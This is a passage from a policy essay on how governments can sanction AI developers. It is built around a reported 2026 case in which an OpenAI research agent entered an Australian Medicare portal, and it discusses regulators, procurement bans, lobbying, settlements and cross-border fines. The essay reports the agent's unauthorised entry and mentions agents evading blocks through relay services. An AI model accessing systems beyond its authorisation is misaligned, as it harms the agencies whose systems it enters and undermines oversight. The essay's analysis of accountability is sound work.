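A supporter could answer that a single national rule could miss differences between agencies, since heavy traffic that barely affects a large tax website might disable a small archive. Agencies should therefore set technical limits for their own sites, such as the number of requests an agent may send in an hour, and one regulator should decide whether and how to sanction developers who ignore them.

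### Powers short of a sanction

An injured agency needs a way to make a slow regulator act. A British law of 2002 lets certain consumer groups make a "super-complaint" about a market that harms consumers, and the authority must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. Australia introduced a similar procedure for its consumer regulator in 2024. A law on AI agents could give every injured agency the same right, with a shorter deadline for urgent cases. The regulator could still decide to do nothing, but it would have to explain why, and a court could review whether the refusal was lawful.

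The agency also needs information. After the 2022 breaches at Optus, a telecoms company, and Medibank, a health insurer, Services Australia acknowledged in its response plans that it "does not have legislated authority to compel third-parties to share information" when a breach exposes credentials it has issued. ANAO recommended that the government consider ways to get the agency timely notice of such breaches when they involve Medicare numbers or similar identifiers. The Attorney-General's Department agreed. The privacy regulator agreed in principle, but said the change might need new legislation and that any duty to notify should specify which organisations it covers and how serious a breach must be to trigger it.

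This recommendation would not have covered the Medicare case, because it concerns companies that lose Medicare numbers to an attacker. OpenAI's agent was the intruder, and it is not known to have taken any numbers. The government could close both gaps in one bill by letting a public body demand logs and other records that relate to its own systems or identifiers, whether the company holding them was the victim or the source of the breach. If the company refuses, the regulator should handle it rather than the public body.

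Litigants can get the same evidence through the courts, but more slowly. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* mentions discovery and subpoenas as ways to gather information for a possible privacy claim. US federal law also lets a court order a company to produce documents for use in a foreign lawsuit, which could be useful against a developer in San Francisco.

Cost recovery compensates the agency without requiring it to judge anyone's guilt. The US hacking statute already allows civil claims for losses of at least $5,000 in a year, and it counts foreign governments as possible claimants. Services Australia could therefore try to sue OpenAI in America, but it would have to prove that the company intentionally accessed the portal without authorisation, which is the same problem prosecutors have. A new statute could avoid this problem by making the developer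 pay for reasonable investigation and repair regardless of intent. The agency should not be able to charge for improvements it needed anyway. If it spent $300,000 investigating an intrusion and $2 million replacing an obsolete portal, the developer should normally owe only the $300,000.

An injunction is a court order to stop doing something, and a judge can grant a temporary one within days or even hours. It suits an ongoing attack, such as agents flooding a site with requests. It could not have stopped the Medicare entry, because that had ended 12 weeks before the agency heard of it.

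Agencies can also block agents without asking a court, but a ban on OpenAI's IP addresses would not stop requests that come through relay services. Blocking the relays too could shut out members of the public who use them. Offering agents a separate access point with a free key and a request limit would probably be more effective. Honest developers would have little reason to avoid it, and a prosecutor would have a much clearer case against an agent that ignored it and bypassed the agency's blocks.

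### Exclusion from government contracts

Agencies that buy AI services can threaten to stop buying them. This power is tempting because they already have it, but it is easy to misuse, as a 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic shows.

Anthropic had a contract with the department and refused to drop its bans on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. That label was designed for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Hegseth also said that companies doing business with the military could not do business with Anthropic.

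Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures in her case. She found that the government had probably been retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no proper chance to respond. She added that the department could have just stopped using Claude. But in April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under a different procurement law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Neither interim ruling settled whether the department had acted lawfully. In the meantime the company remained barred from defence contracts but could work for other agencies.

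The case shows what can go wrong when one body is the customer, the accuser and the judge. The department was in a commercial dispute with Anthropic, and it used a security power that could have damaged the company's business with firms that had no part in it. The courts provided a check, but Anthropic waited about a month for the first ruling, and a second court then ruled differently. The case is only an indirect test of sanctions for intrusions, because nobody had accused Anthropic's agents of breaking into a military computer.

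An agency should be free to stop using a supplier it no longer trusts. A government-wide ban needs more safeguards for the company, because it works much like a fine. American procurement rules have long allowed agencies to bar a company only to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment", and normally require notice and a chance to reply. For AI intrusions, a central procurement office could decide on a ban based on the regulator's findings, limit it to the kind of product that failed, and end it when the company fixes the fault.

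### General regulators and American consumer law

A general regulator has no dispute with the company and can act under existing laws, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is doing. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has said the investigation could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

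The Commission enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. If a company had promised customers that its agents stayed within set limits while knowing that they often did not, the Commission could bring a deception case without proving that anyone intended an intrusion.

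This approach is weak because the victim in the Medicare case was not a consumer. An Australian agency had to repair its portal, and no patient appears to have lost anything. The Commission could act on the company's conduct in California, because its powers cover foreign commerce when important conduct takes place in the United States, but it would still have to show a misleading promise or an injury to consumers. A developer that made no promises about its research models might therefore avoid a sanction.

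The Commission's power to fine is also limited. It usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a company's first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead it obtains an order, and a company that breaks the order can face very large penalties. Facebook, for instance, paid $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated a 2012 order. The orders can also be demanding. In 2021 the Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial recognition algorithms developed with photos from users the company had misled. An order to keep research models off the live internet would be consistent with such earlier orders.

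The Commission's independence has been less secure since President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. A company under investigation, or a rival, might now wonder whether a political favour would help.

Australian regulators have similar gaps in their powers. The privacy regulator can act only if personal information is involved, and the consumer regulator can act only if it finds a misleading statement or something like it.

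### Australia's planned AI regulator

The Australian government began its review of the Medicare incident on 24 September. Under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference*, the review was to assess whether the country's laws and procedures were fit for an AI-driven cyber incident. Its scope included reporting, information sharing between agencies, AI companies' duties, government network security, and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents.

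The department reviewed the government's response with help from Services Australia, the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI and two cyber security bodies, the Australian Signals Directorate and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. It was sensible to ask Services Australia, the injured agency, what had happened, but it was also helping to review its own response. The public cannot tell how critical the review was of the agency because the findings are secret. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place", according to Information Age. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that, a few weeks earlier, the government had ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems.

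On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all. They include mandatory incident reporting, protection for companies that report, and possible new criminal offences. They also cover AI training for agency staff, stronger basic cyber defences and fewer government systems that outsiders can reach over the internet. EconoTimes reports that the AI Safety Institute is to consider what capacity it needs for research and testing, and that agencies with national crisis plans should propose any changes by the end of 2026. The review also recommends that the government encourage frontier companies to set up research and training in Australia, which means ministers will be trying to attract the same companies they plan to regulate.

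Accepting the recommendations commits the government to less than it might appear to. Several of them, including those on reporting and criminal law, only ask officials to consider or explore something. The firmer promise came in the same day's announcement of an AI safety regulator, which would enforce six obligations on frontier companies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists them:

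- maintain security controls at every stage of developing and deploying a model
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- rapidly notify the government of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

The government has promised "significant penalties" for companies that breach the rules but has not said how large they will be. According to ABC News, the standards would apply to all frontier companies that want to operate in Australia.

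Three bodies would share the work. The Office of AI, in the Prime Minister's department, is drafting the standards. The AI Safety Institute, in the industry department, would test models, and the regulator would enforce the rules. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, by Ayres and Charlton, describes the Institute's present job as evaluating AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. Keeping the testers separate from the enforcer helps because engineers may speak more openly to people who cannot fine them. The arrangement will work only if the regulator can see the test results and order further tests. Britain also has expert testers, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the gaps in the British system include a lack of statutory powers for model access and of a power to stop dangerous activity.

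Australia also regulates foreign technology companies through a small specialist body, the eSafety Commissioner, first appointed in 2015 to deal with online harm. In 2023 the Commissioner imposed a A$610,500 penalty on X, the social media company, for not fully answering questions about child abuse material. X challenged it, and an appeal court ruled for the Commissioner in July 2025. A specialist body can therefore win against a large American company, but the Commissioner took almost two years to defend a penalty that X could easily afford.

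Much of the design is still open. In July the government expected to introduce the bill in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that by November the government planned to introduce the bill in 2027 but had set no date. Parliament must then pass it and the regulator will need staff, so the regulator may not bring its first case before 2028.

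The bill will have to define a frontier company. Government documents describe frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, which is not clear enough for a court. The bill will also have to specify whether "operate in Australia" includes a developer that sells nothing there but whose agents visit Australian websites. If such developers are excluded, the regulator could have no power over the kind of intrusion that led to its creation. When journalists asked Anthony Albanese whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

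Ministers have not announced how independent the regulator will be. If it sits inside a department, a minister negotiating with an AI company over a new data centre could pressure its staff. The head should have a fixed term, and the regulator should publish its reasons for closing cases as well as for bringing them. It should ask a court to impose large penalties, as other Australian regulators do, but be able to issue urgent temporary orders itself.

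The six obligations all fall on companies and give the injured agency no role. The bill could give the agency the right to refer a case and receive a reasoned answer, demand the relevant logs, and claim the cost of investigation and repair. It should also let the regulator inspect the agency's security after a breach and publish its findings, leaving out any unfixed weakness. Services Australia would find this uncomfortable, but a court asked to penalise a company for entering a public system will want to know how well the agency had protected it.

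## Why enforcement against large AI companies is often weak

Australia's planned AI regulator could have all the powers it needs and still hesitate to use them against a company as large as OpenAI. Big companies sometimes escape punishment because of political influence, which critics tend to blame, but the regulator may also lack staff, the company may be in another country, or there may be no law to enforce.

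### Capture and lobbying

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation it wants because the groups that gain and lose from a rule differ greatly in size. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $50 million each and save 250 million people $2 each. The rule is worth having because it would save $500 million at a cost of $250 million. But each company would spend millions to stop it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to protect $2. Five companies can also agree on a plan and share its cost much more easily than 250 million people can.

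Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers had many trucks and where the railways, which competed with trucks, had less to lose. That pattern fits his theory, but it could also be simply that farming states needed bigger trucks.

It is easier to allege regulatory capture than to prove it. Under the standard set out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, accusers must say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended the change and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

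Some of the best evidence comes from finance. In *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement* (2014), Maria Correia found that American companies with stronger political connections, through donations and lobbying, were less likely to face enforcement action over their accounts and paid lower penalties if they did. But connected companies may differ from others in ways the study could not measure. Evidence is mixed on whether officials go easy on an industry they hope to join. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues looked at lawyers who left the US securities regulator for firms that defended the companies it pursued. It found that they had generally been tougher than their colleagues while at the regulator, perhaps because being tough was a way to demonstrate their skill.

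AI companies' lobbying is growing quickly. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the American watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in those months, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These sums are small for such companies. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times. At its 2025 rate, the company earned that much in about an hour and a half.

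No one can tell from the totals what the companies asked for. Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, to $3.53 million, and outspent Nvidia in the second quarter, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. It was publicly calling for mandatory testing at the time, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic may also have lobbied for rules that favor it over its rivals, which is the kind of influence Stigler had in mind.

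### Election spending

The industry has also put money into elections through super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

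Election money can influence enforcement by frightening legislators who have not yet taken a side. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Other state legislators could easily conclude that sponsoring an AI bill might end their careers.

But the result is weaker evidence of the industry's power than it looks, because Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In November, the candidate Leading the Future spent the most on in a competitive race lost, as did most Republicans either network supported.

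Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Much of the rest of their general-election money went to candidates in safe seats. That money could hardly change who won, but it may have bought goodwill from people who will vote on AI bills, which nobody can measure until those bills come up.

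### Governments that need the companies

Governments depend on AI developers for investment, services and help with security, so ministers may be reluctant to confront them publicly. Australia had accepted much of this dependence before the Medicare intrusion. In December 2025 OpenAI and NEXTDC, an Australian data-centre operator, announced plans for a A$7 billion site in western Sydney. The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, called it "a terrific outcome for our economy" in a joint ministerial statement (Charlton, Chalmers and Ayres, in *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*).

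OpenAI is to be a main customer of the site, which will also handle sensitive government work, according to Austrade's *Global AI leaders bet on Australia’s success*. The first phase should open from late 2027, the same year Parliament is due to consider the AI safety bill. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, is spending A$25 billion in Australia through 2029, partly on a cyber defence scheme with the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency that Services Australia notified about OpenAI's agent.

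Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, sees working closely with developers as the main lesson of the Medicare case. "This is not a technology that we can run away from," he said in November, as Stanciuc reported. He also said that developers' models should undergo independent testing. Close cooperation has a practical benefit, since Services Australia knew nothing about the intrusion until OpenAI told it, and a government on bad terms with a developer might not get the next warning. But a government can cooperate with developers without being lenient, just as aviation authorities work with airlines every day and still ground them.

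Relying on a company for information may be a bigger problem than relying on its investment. On 24 September Marles called the breach "utterly unacceptable" but its impact "relatively minor", and said the system had "not been in any way compromised", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The taskforce that was to decide whether the breach was illegal had hardly begun its work. Marles had probably relied on OpenAI's first description of the intrusion, which the company replaced with a more serious one four days later.

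The Apple tax case in Ireland is a clearer example of economic dependence. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, one of the country's largest employers. Ireland fought the order in court for eight years, arguing that it had given Apple no special treatment, but it also had an obvious interest in remaining attractive to multinationals.

Nothing comparable has come to light in Australia. The government's memorandum with Anthropic has no legal effect and "does not confer any preferential treatment" in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions (Australian Government (2026)). Officials could still be tactful towards Anthropic, but the company could not rely on the memorandum in court. The government also criticised OpenAI publicly and, within seven weeks of announcing the breach, promised a regulator with significant penalties. It would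 probably have said less if it were afraid of losing the data centre.

### Budgets and staff

A regulator with few investigators tends to choose cases it can win cheaply, and a rich defendant can make any case expensive. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which is to test models for the new regulator, has A$29.8 million over four years, according to the government's response to a Senate report on AI. That is roughly US$5 million a year, less than OpenAI's average revenue for four hours in 2025. Britain's equivalent gets about £66 million a year.

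Pay widens the gap. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, so the Australian institute's annual budget would cover about three such awards.

A large company can also contest every point of law. In August 2026 X won a Federal Court ruling that a platform cannot fall into two service categories at once, so only one of two Australian online safety instruments applied to X, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court frees X Corp from second online safety standard* (2026). X may simply have been right, but a regulator with a small legal budget will think carefully before starting a case that could last years.

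However, a regulator does not need to match a developer's spending. Transluce used public records to trace agents across American and Canadian government websites. With the legal power to demand the developers' logs, the same researchers could have found out much more at little extra cost. A bill that the Australian government proposed in June 2026 is a model for such a power. It would let the eSafety Commissioner demand board minutes and internal emails, and would double maximum fines to A$99 million, according to *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026). The AI Safety Institute's budget is also an incomplete guide, because the government has not said how much the new regulator will get.

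### Settlements

Prosecutors who have a strong case against a large company often settle. In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the law professor Brandon Garrett studied 255 agreements that American prosecutors made with organisations between 2001 and 2012. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but suspend it, usually for two or three years. The company admits certain facts, pays a penalty, cooperates and promises to improve its controls. If it keeps its promises, prosecutors drop the charge and the company avoids a conviction. A non-prosecution agreement is similar, but prosecutors never file the charge.

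Prosecutors often fear that a conviction would destroy the company. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after it was convicted in 2002 of obstructing an investigation of its client Enron. Most of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. A conviction could also badly damage an AI developer and harm its customers, especially if the developer lost its government contracts.

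Garrett found that executives or employees faced charges in only about a third of the cases, and only about a quarter of the agreements required an independent monitor. He doubted that prosecutors checked whether companies had really changed. Boeing's later case supports him. In January 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to defer a charge of deceiving regulators about the plane. In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement. A judge rejected a plea deal, and in 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge in return for commitments worth about $1.1 billion.

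Settlements can also achieve more than a trial would. In 2008 Siemens, the German engineering company, pleaded guilty to bribery-related offences, paid about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities, replaced most of its senior managers and rebuilt its controls under a monitor. A court that only imposed a fine could not have required all of this. A settlement over an AI intrusion could include measures that regulators find hard to order, such as giving an engineer access to the company's training logs for several years.

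Australia has no statutory scheme for deferred prosecution, but its regulators often agree on a penalty with the company and ask a court to approve it. The A$5.8 million privacy penalty against Australian Clinical Labs was set this way. The judge must find the sum appropriate, which is a useful check, but neither side has any reason to argue that it is too low.

### Collecting a fine from another country

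Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that the "Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and American courts still largely follow that rule. They will usually enforce a foreign judgment that orders one party to compensate another, but not one that imposes a fine payable to a foreign state. Punishing people is one of a government's basic powers, and a court that collected another country's fines might have to decide which foreign laws were fair enough to enforce. California's statute on foreign judgments excludes "a fine or other penalty".

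If an Australian court fined OpenAI A$50 million, the government could not expect a judge in San Francisco to enforce the fine. The judge would be more likely to enforce an order to repay the cost of investigating the Medicare intrusion, because that order would compensate the agency. This strengthens the case for giving agencies a separate right to recover costs.

Regulators can struggle to enforce fines against a company with no office in their country, as with Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed about €96 million in fines and late-compliance penalties on Clearview, which argued that European law did not apply to it. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, saying that the company had ignored the fines. Britain's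 £7.5 million fine was still in dispute that month, when a tribunal confirmed that the regulator had jurisdiction and sent the case back to a lower tribunal.

Even companies with large local offices can delay paying fines. Ireland's privacy regulator supervises Meta, TikTok and other companies whose European headquarters are in Dublin. It had imposed just over €4 billion in fines since 2020 but collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to Irish press reports in January 2026. Irish law requires a court to confirm each fine, and an appeal stops collection. WhatsApp's challenge to a €225 million fine from 2021 was still unresolved at the start of 2026. Most of the outstanding fines may still be collected, but a company that pays after six years has had the use of the money without paying interest.

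Courts may also refuse to make orders that apply abroad. In April 2024 the eSafety Commissioner told X to remove a video of the stabbing of a bishop in a Sydney church. X hid it from users in Australia but would not delete it worldwide. The Federal Court declined to extend a temporary order, partly because other countries would probably have ignored or resented it, and the Commissioner dropped the case. She has since taken Telegram, a messaging platform run from Dubai, to court over terrorist material, with penalties of up to A$54.6 million (AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner takes Telegram to court over pro-terror material* (2026)). Even if she wins, Australia may not be able to collect the penalty.

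### Threats of trade retaliation

The American government may decline to collect a foreign fine, and it may also retaliate. A White House memorandum of February 2025 raised the possibility of tariffs against countries that target American companies with taxes, fines and regulations. After the EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking its rules on online platforms, the US trade representative named European companies, including SAP and Spotify, that could face restrictions in return. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had helped create the rules.

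Such threats sometimes succeed. In June 2025, President Trump ended trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, the day before the first payments were due. But the EU fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, and Google €2.95 billion that September. The EU's trade commissioner had reportedly held up the Google decision for a few days during tariff negotiations. Pressure can therefore delay a fine without stopping it. It may also have made some fines smaller, but outsiders cannot check that without knowing what officials first proposed.

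Companies have started to use the same argument. In July 2026 X accused Australia of undermining US law by giving the eSafety Commissioner new powers to gather information, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk’s X Says Australia Social Media Ban Crackdown Undermines International Law* (2026). The planned AI regulator will probably hear it too, since nearly all the companies it supervises will be American. Australia also relies on the United States for its defence, so American officials could make ministers nervous without mentioning tariffs.

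### Washington against the states

The US federal government has tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have suspended state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states whose laws officials considered too burdensome could also lose some broadband funding.

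An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California can keep enforcing SB 53 unless Congress or a court stops it. But a small state may decide that a new law is not worth a lawsuit and the loss of federal money. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that super PACs backed by figures from OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules and punish legislators who promoted them.

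There is a good argument for a single national rule, because developers sell the same model in every state and fifty definitions of a reportable incident would do more to increase paperwork than to improve safety. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, a developer that hid an incident might face no AI-specific sanction anywhere in the country. States have also won larger sums than many national regulators. In privacy cases, Texas obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 and $1.375 billion from Google in 2025.

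For now, federal policy relies heavily on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord's commitments as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

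A company that misses these deadlines breaks a promise, but nobody can fine it for that alone. The Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case if the company had told its customers that it was complying. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on earlier commitments, made to the Biden administration. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the companies averaged only 17%. The scores count only what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more than their scores suggest.

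### A lack of will or a gap in the law

OpenAI may have avoided criminal penalties in Australia because of either political protection or a gap in the law. A small, unknown developer would have faced charges on the same facts if the reason was political protection, but not if it was a gap in the law.

The gap explains the known facts better than ministerial intervention does. Prosecutors would have struggled to prove knowledge against a developer of any size. ABC News reported that, after the review, it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. There is no public evidence that a minister intervened, though outsiders cannot rule it out while the review's findings remain secret.

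Politics may still explain why the law had a gap. In September 2024 the government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead. OpenAI announced the Sydney data centre in the same week, and the industry minister, Tim Ayres, said "stable policy settings" were critical to attracting private investment. On 1 April 2026, eleven weeks before the Medicare intrusion, the government confirmed that existing laws would remain the foundation of its approach.

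This case meets only part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Policy moved in a direction that many technology companies wanted, but the case does not show that those companies caused the change. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had also recommended pausing the safeguards, and ministers may have agreed with its reasoning. The proposed safeguards might not have covered an unreleased research model anyway.

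### When large companies paid or changed

Large technology companies do comply when an authority can reach their customers or money. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

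Brazil went much further against X. In August 2024 the company closed its Brazilian office after refusing court orders to suspend certain accounts. Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes blocked the platform and froze the local accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls. X had appointed a legal representative and paid about $5 million in fines by October, and the judge let it return.

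The episode also shows the drawbacks of such methods. More than 20 million Brazilians lost a service they used, and de Moraes held one company liable for another's debts. In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on him and high tariffs on Brazil, citing his orders to American platforms among other grievances. It lifted the sanctions on him that December.

*OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that in the Medicare case, OpenAI changed its research practices without being fined or ordered to, and said it would set up an Australian task force. Publicity and the fear of future regulation can influence a company that wants to do business in a country. But OpenAI could reverse the changes once attention moves on.

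### Remedies and their limits

A levy on developers would fund a regulator without a yearly argument over the budget. The EU already charges very large online platforms a supervision fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Loss-making companies pay nothing under that formula, so a levy on AI developers would work better if based on revenue. At 0.05% of revenue, OpenAI would have owed $6.5 million for 2025, more than the Australian AI Safety Institute's annual budget.

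A regulator funded by the companies it oversees can come to depend on a few of them. Washington Mutual, an American savings bank, supplied between 12% and 15% of its regulator's revenue before it failed in 2008. Senate investigators later found that examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, while their agency took almost no formal action. Australia might have fewer than ten frontier companies to charge. Parliament should therefore fix the rate by law and have the Treasury collect the money, so that a company could not punish the regulator by leaving.

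If the regulator had to publish its reasons whenever it closed a serious case, both regulatory capture and legal gaps would be easier to see. If the Australian authorities had explained that they could not prove knowledge, Parliament would have known what to change, and critics would have had less reason to suspect a favour. Officials could still give vague reasons, so a court or an auditor should be able to inspect the full file.

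Joint action by several countries helps because a developer can do without the revenue from one small market but not from ten. It also makes trade retaliation more expensive for the country that threatens it. Australia's and Britain's privacy regulators investigated Clearview together in 2020 and 2021, so neither had to gather all the evidence alone. But they could not impose a common penalty. Britain issued a fine, Australia ordered the company to delete its images of Australians, and Clearview fought both decisions. Countries could do more by agreeing to enforce each other's penalties, as Australia and New Zealand already do for many civil penalties, though the United States is unlikely to accept this for its own AI companies.

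A law can also require a foreign developer to appoint a local representative, as EU law already does for many non-EU providers of general-purpose models. The regulator can then serve documents on the representative and question it, but if it is a law firm with a small office, it cannot pay a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's planned data centre might not help either, because NEXTDC is building it and OpenAI will be a customer, so seizing the building would punish NEXTDC instead of OpenAI.

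Money is easier to reach, because an Australian court can order local customers to pay the government what they owe a developer. Parliament could also require the largest developers to deposit a sum or provide a bank guarantee before they sell in Australia, and to pay any disputed fine into a held account while they appeal. Apple paid its disputed Irish tax into such an account, so Ireland received more than €14 billion soon after the final ruling in 2024. A deposit would do little against a developer that sells nothing in Australia and whose AI agents only visit Australian websites. The government would still need help from that developer's home country.
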